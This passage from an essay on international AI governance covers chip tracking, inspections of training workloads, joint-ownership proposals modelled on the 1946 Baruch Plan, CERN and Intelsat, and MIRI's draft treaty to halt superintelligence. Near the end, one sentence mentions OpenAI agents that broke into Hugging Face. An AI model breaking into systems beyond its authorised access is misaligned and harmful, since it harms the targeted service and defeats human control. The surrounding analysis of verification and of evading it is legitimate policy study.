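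American law may soon require something like this. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act would make exporters track advanced chips abroad through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements potentially unworkable, but Nvidia has now said that it will make some foreign cloud providers use its tracking software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. China would be very unlikely to accept a register run by the US Commerce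 Department, but the law would test the technique on a large scale, and a neutral agency could later adopt it.

Without any new technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, check their serial numbers against a register and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that such access can often make up for missing technology, while most other verification methods need years of research. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and the data centres may be hard to spot.

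Developers are getting better at training models across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Frontier models are far larger, but inspectors may eventually have to cover sites with only a few thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest also restricting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training with other groups.

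#### Checks on declared workloads

After counting every chip, inspectors would still need to find out what the chips are computing. In one method, the developer saves snapshots of a model throughout its training, along with a record of the data it used. An inspector picks a few segments of the training at random, repeats the calculations and compares the results with the snapshots. If 10% of the records were false and the inspector could recognise a false one, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The developer will not hand its model to a foreign government, and the inspector will not trust the developer's computers, so the inspector would need to repeat the calculations in a small data centre that both sides had secured.

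Inspectors could also infer from outside what chips are doing, because training uses electricity and network connections in a recognisable way. Ansari cites software that identified training with 95% accuracy. But the data came from owners who were not trying to hide anything, and even a 5% rate of false alarms would mean investigating 500 of every 10,000 legitimate jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses deliberate concealment, using electrical recordings from Nvidia chips that include training hidden inside work declared as something else. Inspectors could also intercept the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for this that both sides could trust, but so far it is only a schematic design.

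#### Mechanisms on the chip

A chip could count its own operations, or stop working when a licence ran out. One design Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, and would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts the AI chip and a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that developers could design and test one version of the enclosure in less than two years, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed the idea as research. Ansari also cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop a counter on the chip, and four more years for enough of these chips to enter use. A programme that started today would finish in the first half of the 2030s. By then China may rely much less on chips from American allies, in which case those allies could no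 longer insist on these features.

Ansari thinks it is enough for inspectors to be able to see that someone has tampered with such a chip, just as a seal on a plutonium container shows that someone has opened it but doesn't stop them. Licences raise a harder political problem, since whoever issues them could shut down another country's computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

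#### People who know

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre depends on many people, including hardware sellers, air-conditioning technicians and researchers, and any of them might reveal a secret project. If 500 people knew about a secret training run and each had a one-in-500 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63%.

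That calculation assumes that people decide independently and have somewhere safe to go. Biopreparat had far more than 500 employees, yet the first senior scientist to expose it defected in 1989, about 15 years after it began. Whistleblowing would probably work better in California than in a Chinese military laboratory, so a treaty that relied on it would expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating. Intelligence agencies could correct some of the imbalance, but governments seldom want to show their evidence, because it may reveal their sources.

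Several imperfect methods can together be enough to deter cheating. Three independent checks, each with a 20% chance of catching a cheat, would have a 49% chance between them, well above the 32.5% that made cheating unprofitable in the invented race. The checks would have to work quickly, though, and they would not be independent if one successful deception, such as a secret shipment of unregistered chips, defeated all three.

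### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object to such comparisons because AI has uses throughout the economy and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Inspection is a good test of this view, since some nuclear inspection practices transfer well to AI and others hardly at all.

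A finished model is a file that can be copied without loss, whereas someone who steals enough uranium for one bomb can't duplicate it. A model with a trillion adjustable values takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Belfield argues that inspectors should concentrate on training because, unlike the file it produces, it needs expensive equipment and a great deal of power. This makes sense, but it gives inspectors only one chance, because once training ends, control depends on whether the developer can keep thieves out. A treaty would also have to stop developers from publishing dangerous models for anyone to download. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping such models in heavily guarded, closely monitored data centres.

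Better training methods also reduce the number of chips inspectors have to look for. If the operations needed for a given capability fell to a third of the previous level every year, a run that took 29,000 chips would need about 3,200 after two years, or about 1,600 if the chips were also twice as fast. Developers can also get round a threshold by training a small model on the output of a larger one, or by giving a model more computing power when people use it.

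Advocates reply that governments can revise the threshold, and Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals to do so every year or even every couple of months. Belfield, however, expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only the largest models. Inspectors could manage that for a long time, because they would only have to monitor the few developers at the frontier. Lowering the threshold to keep a particular danger out of everyone's reach would eventually mean inspecting universities and small companies too. Inspection can delay the spread of a dangerous capability for some years, but probably can't prevent it for good.

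Inspectors would find it harder to monitor how a model is used than how it is trained. Fujimoto and Benz recall that a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can similarly show whether a model will cause harm. Large-scale use is somewhat easier to detect, because running hundreds of thousands of copies of a model as researchers would require a large data centre, which inspectors could find. But a military staff using a model to choose targets might need only a few servers, which would fit in a truck.

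The political conditions differ too. Hatz describes an argument that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting them. The Soviet Union had earlier rejected the Baruch Plan for international control, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Belfield replies that tests of frontier models will produce evidence that governments could agree on. They may, but Washington and Beijing could accept the same evidence of danger and still disagree about who should slow down.

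### Inspecting military data centres

An exact copy of the nuclear system would leave out the most important sites. The IAEA does not inspect the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers, and other countries may withdraw uranium from its checks to fuel submarines. For AI, the United States and China most need checking, and either could move a forbidden project to a military base. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply their treaty to military models as well as civilian ones.

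Chemical weapons inspectors already enter military depots. The United States and the Soviet Union went further under their 1987 treaty, each stationing inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left the gate. New START, a later treaty, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in March 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. These arrangements worked partly because inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them.

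They could count chips in the same way, but checking what the chips were doing would be much harder. Military data centres hold intelligence and war plans, and any device a rival attached would look like a spying tool. The two governments could instead allow each other a limited number of chips in closed military sites. With 5,000 of the chips in the earlier example, an army would need about 580 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would stay outside and check deliveries, the power supply and cable capacity. The limit would have to apply to the whole country, because six such sites working together could reach that total in about 100 days.

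Armed forces would resist a limit that low because they want more computing every year, and the two sides would have to keep lowering it as methods improved. The limit also would not show whether a model was sorting supplies or choosing targets. Inspection could therefore be more useful for exposing a secret military project to build superintelligence, and so easing the fear of a sudden shift of power, than for enforcing rules on autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

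China has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear weapons, but it admits chemical weapons inspectors to its industrial plants. It would be easier to begin with civilian data centres, where the two governments could test inspection methods before either had to admit inspectors to military sites.

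## Putting advanced AI under joint ownership

Inspectors have to judge whether a country is using its data centres for something forbidden. Their job would be easier if a single organisation owned by several countries did all the most dangerous work, because anyone else doing it would plainly be breaking the rules. The United States proposed this for nuclear energy in 1946, and several researchers have since adapted the idea to AI.

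### The nuclear plan of 1946

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control nuclear energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The group first considered inspection but soon rejected it as the main safeguard. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that peaceful and military nuclear work are nearly the same for much of the process. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank, and few good scientists would want such a dreary job.

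The consultants proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and license safer reactors to individual countries. Any dangerous plant built by anyone else would be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain little, because its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

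President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no great power should be able to veto it. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

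The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported its counter-proposal to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. Each order left one side exposed. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and end its own bomb project before the United States gave up its bombs, while the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise.

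Truman refused to disarm without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, recounts that the Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on the plan at the end of December, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Both countries continued their weapons programmes.

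These positions are well documented, but it is less clear whether either government wanted an agreement. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's personal files, most of them about the last three months of 1946. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says they show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Some historians think Baruch's demand on the veto wrecked a plan that Moscow might have negotiated over. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that stopped the crash bomb programme he had ordered in August 1945.

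American sincerity is also in doubt, since the consultants' report left open when the United States would stop making bombs. A government risks little by supporting a plan it expects its rival to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that support for radical schemes of control can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical".

The American lead made agreement harder because the United States could wait for better guarantees and the Soviet Union did not want a treaty that would keep it in second place. Barnard and colleagues reported a general view that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years later.

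### Four designs for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, come closest to the 1946 plan. One heavily guarded laboratory, perhaps in Singapore, would do all the world's most advanced AI research. Member countries would ban large training runs everywhere else and make cloud companies block them. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took to train, so it would now outlaw models far weaker than those on sale. The laboratory would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would build stronger ones only if it succeeded. It would share discoveries such as new medicines with all members. *Taking control* (2023) argues that the same consortium would put powerful AI under democratic oversight. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and leave aside whether governments would agree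 to the ban.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a less drastic model. European countries founded it in 1954, when accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Each member state has one vote on its council, and CERN publishes its results and does no military work. A similar centre for AI could give universities and small countries access to very large computers, while companies carried on as before. Governments could easily accept this, but it would do little to slow an AI race. Belfield thinks the comparison fails for frontier models, because rivals would try to steal them, whereas they can share a particle accelerator because it has little military value.

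The research organisation Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each country's votes depended on how much it used the network, which gave the United States about 60%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed the support of members with another 12.5% to pass important ones. The allies accepted American dominance partly because the agreement was temporary. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%. Negotiators set Intelsat up in only two years, and its satellites covered the globe by 1969.

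Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Their organisation would own the models and hire a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to build them. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

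The voting rules need more work. If only the founders held voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement on its own. The allies' only check would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. That rule is in the plan's summary but missing from the draft treaty.

Timing is another difficulty. Intelsat's members expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect a better deal later. Forethought's draft would allow the permanent agreement to be delayed for up to five years after AGI arrives. If the United States had gained an overwhelming advantage by then, it would have little reason to give up votes.

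Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and their leading AI companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Countries in that programme received technology and aircraft in an order based largely on how much they paid. In the AI version, the United States would make the decisions and notify or consult its allies, who could leave if they were unhappy. The partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Private frontier projects would not be banned, but companies would have to join the partnership or build smaller models.

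| | MAGIC | Centre like CERN | Intelsat for AGI | US-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the models** | Presumably the consortium | The centre, which publishes its results | The organisation | Not settled, though members could license copies |
| **Who votes** | Not specified | Each member equally | Member countries, by shares | Nobody, because Washington decides |
| **Who gets military access** | Not specified | Nobody | Not specified | The United States first, then allies |
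| **Private developers** | Banned from the frontier | Free to compete | Work under contract, buy shares or stay below a limit of 10²⁷ operations | Join, or build smaller models |

### Fewer inspectors, less sovereignty

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a limit on what each country may train. They found no clear case in which great powers accepted such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Under a monopoly, other countries would lack the means to train at the frontier, so monitors would mainly have to track chips rather than judge which training runs were legitimate. If the United States and Europe pooled their resources, they might also get so far ahead that other countries stopped trying to catch up.

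How much this reduces the need for inspection depends on how many chips countries keep for everyday use. If the monopoly left a country with millions of chips to run software for hospitals and banks, inspectors would still have to look for forbidden training runs hidden among that work. If it moved the chips into its own data centres, there would be little left to inspect, but the hospitals and banks would depend on computers that foreigners could switch off. This dependence would grow as AI became more useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a monopoly could erode national sovereignty.

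A monopoly on frontier AI also does nothing about dangers from weaker models. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that governments would still need some form of global verification if fairly modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

### A request for missile defence

Suppose Japan belongs to the joint organisation and asks to use the organisation's best model to defend against North Korean missiles. The model would help tell warheads from decoys and decide which interceptors to fire. Japan says this is purely defensive, but China objects because better interceptors could also weaken China's ability to retaliate after an attack.

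It is unclear who in MAGIC would have the right to answer Japan's request. China might be one of the consortium's leading members and would probably oppose the request. Even if MAGIC agreed, the model would stay in the laboratory, cut off from the internet, and Japan would get at most a specialised program that the staff had checked. If the laboratory shared that program with every member, as it would a medical discovery, China could study how to defeat it.

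A centre modelled on CERN would refuse military work. But it would also publish its research, which both Japanese and North Korean arms companies could use.

Under Forethought's draft, deploying a model is a major decision. If Japan asked to use one for missile defence, it would need American support, because the other members could not reach the required two-thirds without it. It would probably also need the support of four other founders. China could join as an ordinary member and vote against the request, but could not block it alone. However, if the organisation had already put the model on general sale, Japan might buy access without any vote on missile defence.

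In Belfield's partnership, Japan would ask Washington for help, and Washington would probably want to help an ally that hosts American bases. If Washington refused, Japan could complain, or leave and take its money and its companies' chip-making equipment with it.

Operating the system would be harder than approving it. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. No government would let eight others turn off its missile defence during an attack, or rely on a model at the far end of an undersea cable. Japan would want its own copy, and every copy outside the shared data centres weakens joint control. Intelsat largely avoided this problem because armed forces built separate satellites for their secret messages, but joint ownership of AI is supposed to prevent separate military projects at the frontier.

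### Abuse, accidents and theft

The most serious objection is that whoever captured the only frontier project could dominate everyone else. Belfield accepts that the partnership could reduce the number of leading Western projects from perhaps four to one. Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country is. It argues that members will insist on checks because they fear each other, and that since few democratic leaders want to be dictators, it is unlikely that most leaders in a coalition would. The draft treaty would also forbid the organisation from making its AI loyal to any one country or person.

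Technology could provide further checks. Forethought suggests encrypting each model and giving every founder a part, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe keys that several governments would have to turn before a training run could start. But a model has to be unlocked for people to use it, and half of the computers would be in the United States. If American officials copied a working model before seizing those data centres, the allies' switches could not stop them from using it. The consultants of 1946 proposed a more robust check, giving several countries equivalent plants. For AI, this would mean keeping complete models in several countries, which would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

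Under a single project, every member would also rely on the same model, so one mistake could be disastrous, and no competitor would have built a different model that might reveal its faults. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. But more projects also mean more chances of disaster. If four rivals each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. A single project would then be safer unless its own risk exceeded 34%, and without competitors it could stop to fix a problem without falling behind. The advantage would be smaller if the four rivals used similar methods, because they would tend to share the same faults.

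Joint projects are hard to keep secret. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but Belfield points out that several people, including the German-born British physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield also noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a foreign intelligence service takes level four or five.

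Governments could impose that level of security, and the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. Staff would have to accept intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and cramped, windowless offices. Some of the best researchers would leave, and work would slow. The project's members might tolerate that delay if they had a long lead, but they would be less willing to if China was close behind.

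### How a rival would see an allied project

Belfield wants the partnership to have a clear lead so it can take its time over safety. China would have reason to fear that lead, just as the Soviet Union feared the American lead in 1946, and might consider attacking the project. Belfield replies that an allied project would look less threatening than a purely American one, because Washington would find it hard to persuade its allies and several companies to join a surprise attack in secret. The allies' lack of a vote in Belfield's design weakens this argument, because Washington could act first and tell them afterwards. Forethought's rule that six founders must consent would be more reassuring, provided the treaty included it.

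A rival might also stop racing if it received enough of the benefits. In the hypothetical race between two states, the benefits total 120, with 100 going to the winner and 20 to the loser. If the loser were guaranteed at least 43, a little over a third of the total, each state would do better by being careful whatever the other did. The loser would therefore need more than a token share, but not an equal one.

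Forethought's draft offers far less, reserving 10% of the shares for all countries in good standing, which mainly means those that do not train frontier models without permission. Half of these shares would be divided equally among the countries and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the total. It could join and buy more, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But at most 23% of the shares would be for sale to all other countries and companies combined, and the United States would keep its majority.

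A share of a third would make this a different kind of project, closer to MAGIC, and Trump has said that he will not open American technology to China. Belfield suggests a smaller step, with the partnership sending rivals edited safety tests and some information about its large training runs. It would have to prepare much of this material for its own members anyway. Sharing it could ease China's fear of a secret project, but would give China no reason to stop its own.

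## Treaties to halt superintelligence or to end war

Some researchers want every country to halt work towards superintelligence instead of sharing it. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. Elias Carayannis and John Draper instead want governments to give up war, so that no country builds superintelligence to win one.

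### The draft agreement

MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It begins with a claim from a book by two of the institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A weaker claim would be enough to justify a halt, since MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. It also argues that developers don't know how to make such a system pursue the goals they intend, and that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It concludes that governments should halt development well before it becomes dangerous, possibly for decades.

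A halt in one country would achieve little. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and press all others to join. Members could buy AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them.

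An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have created an international agency with a 15-member council. The council would have included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decided most questions by majority. The November draft replaces it with a council of the United States and China, each with a veto, though they could admit others. A technical body would track chips and review training runs. The smaller council makes the plan more realistic, since neither power would let other countries outvote it on its own security. But the other 191 members of the UN would be expected to accept limits set by two governments.

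### How small a permitted model would be

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the limits of the original draft:

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
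| Keeping AI chips together | Computing power of 16 H100 chips | The chips must be in a monitored data centre |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. About 290 of the chips in the earlier inspection example, instead of 29,000, could reach it in 100 days. They would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. Under the ceiling, a model trained on 10 trillion word fragments could have at most about 17 billion adjustable values, by the usual rule of thumb. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took three times the permitted number of operations. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because many are free to download and impossible to recall, but nobody could improve them much.

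MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit for new models and two years to reach the ceiling. As in the inspection example, it assumes that the chips calculate less precisely and so run about two and a half times as fast. Hobbyists could therefore work without permission, and someone cheating with one small unregistered cluster would need a long time to reach the ceiling. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller registered clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but MIRI admits that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

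*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI, four of which set a hard ceiling on training. MIRI's ceiling is the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations, and the two highest are at 10²⁷. MIRI defends its low ceiling by pointing out that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in a few years will be more capable than one trained with the same number today. The thousandfold gap between the proposals also shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

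### Research, armed forces and existing models

The draft also restricts research into general training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips, because better methods would soon let developers get around a limit on operations. The technical body would classify each kind of restricted work as controlled or banned, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned kind. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed the limit.

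Unlike the civilian laws in Europe and the United States, the draft has no military exemption, so armed forces would have to keep to the same training limits as companies. Their data centres could have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, but the rule on new models would be much harder for them to accept. To train a sonar model with 10²³ operations, the US Navy would have to let inspectors examine the code and data, and a Chinese official on site would have to approve the work in writing. No navy is likely to agree to that, so negotiators would probably have to exempt such models, which would give states an obvious place to hide forbidden projects.

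The draft agreement also does not limit how armies use the AI they are allowed to have, so they could still use it to choose targets, fly drones and interpret warnings of nuclear attack. The agreement would reduce the risk of war mainly by removing the fear that a rival is about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

The draft treaty's treatment of existing models is out of date. It concentrates on training because MIRI thought in 2025 that people could safely keep using those models. MIRI warned that if a finished model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to monitor its use, which is more intrusive than limiting training. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had already trained. A limit on new training would not prevent a repeat, so negotiators would now need to write detailed rules on use.

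### Adoption in stages

MIRI describes one possible route to the agreement in six stages, and does not expect governments to sign all of it at once. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections, and would begin tracking their own chips. In the second, they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance. The agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully.

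The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Their published promises do not appear to include the first-stage pledge on cyberattacks. Adding it would be a useful next step whether or not a halt followed.

### From sanctions to force

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets or refuse visas. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not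 to retaliate.

Leaving would also be hard. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that START, the 1991 nuclear treaty, let either side withdraw with six months' notice. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it.

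These rules have a serious gap because the council can order a short-notice inspection only by consensus, which lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own site. The earlier draft required only a majority. If Chinese intelligence saw signs of a secret American training run and the United States vetoed an inspection, China would have to rely on its own spies, and its remaining remedies would be sanctions and force. The veto makes the agreement acceptable to both powers, but it also removes a peaceful remedy in the most dangerous kind of dispute.

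### Milder proposals

Other campaigns ask for less, or leave the details to governments:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody directly, since it is a demand to governments | Development of superintelligence, until it is safe and the public wants it |
| Letter from AI company staff, July 2026 | Nobody directly | Nothing at once, but it seeks the means to slow automated AI research |
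| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Developers under American law | Superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, with a pause on advanced development |
| MIRI's draft | Member countries and everyone in them | Training above the limits, and research that would get round them |

Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The statement does not say how governments would measure that consensus or enforce the prohibition. This vagueness helped it attract a wide range of supporters, who might disagree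 about any particular treaty.

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development, but did not call for an immediate stop. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly asks how governments can keep the ability to restrict AI if they come to think it too dangerous. MIRI replies that waiting is a gamble because nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and governments have more time to build secret data centres.

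Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November 2026, the American magazine Reason argued that the Act's definitions would criminalise AI that people already use. That month, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The full Act would go much further than the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, but by MIRI's own estimate, a halt in the United States alone would gain only about six months.

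Polls suggest that many Americans would support some kind of restriction. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute, which paid for the survey, campaigns for a prohibition. The wording also makes the first position easy to accept, because few people want anyone to build a dangerous machine before proving it safe. The result is weak evidence of whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or give up better AI for 20 years. AP-NORC, an American polling centre, found in October 2026 that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but they may not want a ban.

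### Whether a halt would be worth the cost

The strongest version of the extinction premise is easy to dispute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that no evidence could ever count against Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their objection has some force, because one can always explain a model's good behavior by saying that it is not yet capable enough to rebel.

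MIRI's case withstands this objection if the risk is merely substantial, but how large the risk must be depends on the harm a halt would do. If a 20-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved five million lives a year, for example, 100 million lives would be lost, equal to about 1.2% of the people now alive. To save more of the people now alive than were lost, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1.2 percentage points. On these figures, people who accept the median expert estimate of around 5% should favour a halt if it would remove most of the risk and not just postpone it, but those who put the risk at one in 1,000 should not. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt, and counting the chance that it led to a war would weaken it.

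MIRI acknowledges that its plan would give up useful AI, hurt investors and end the American lead. It says the loss would be limited because people could keep existing models and develop new ones for particular jobs. This reply is convincing for software that reads X-rays but weaker for scientific research, where a general model that can combine several fields may be more useful than a set of specialised ones.

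### Whether a halt could last

If better methods keep cutting the operations needed to train a model to a third every year, as the past trend cited by MIRI suggests, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. After eight years it would take 10²², which 16 chips can do in a week. To keep today's frontier models above the ceiling for 18 years, the research ban would have to slow the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to about 1.3. A single discovery could undo much of that slowdown. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold.

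Growth in the number of chips causes a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As both acquire more computing power, a secret project could reach the old frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one example, the pause can hold for about 19 months. Safety research that both sides carry out and verify extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they are far short of the decades MIRI has in mind. MIRI's draft partly addresses the problem by letting the council cap yearly chip production, which would remove this time limit if both countries complied.

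### Policing research

Enforcing the research ban would be harder than counting chips, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics. MIRI's main reason for optimism is that few people do this work. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and governments could make AI researchers a similar offer.

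About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, however, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without anyone noticing. Existing models could also help them, and inspectors can't question a model about whom it has worked for, as they could a person. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how to check such a ban, leaves open which research should be forbidden. Deciding this is the main difficulty, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

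American courts might not allow the ban on publishing. US law already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates free speech.

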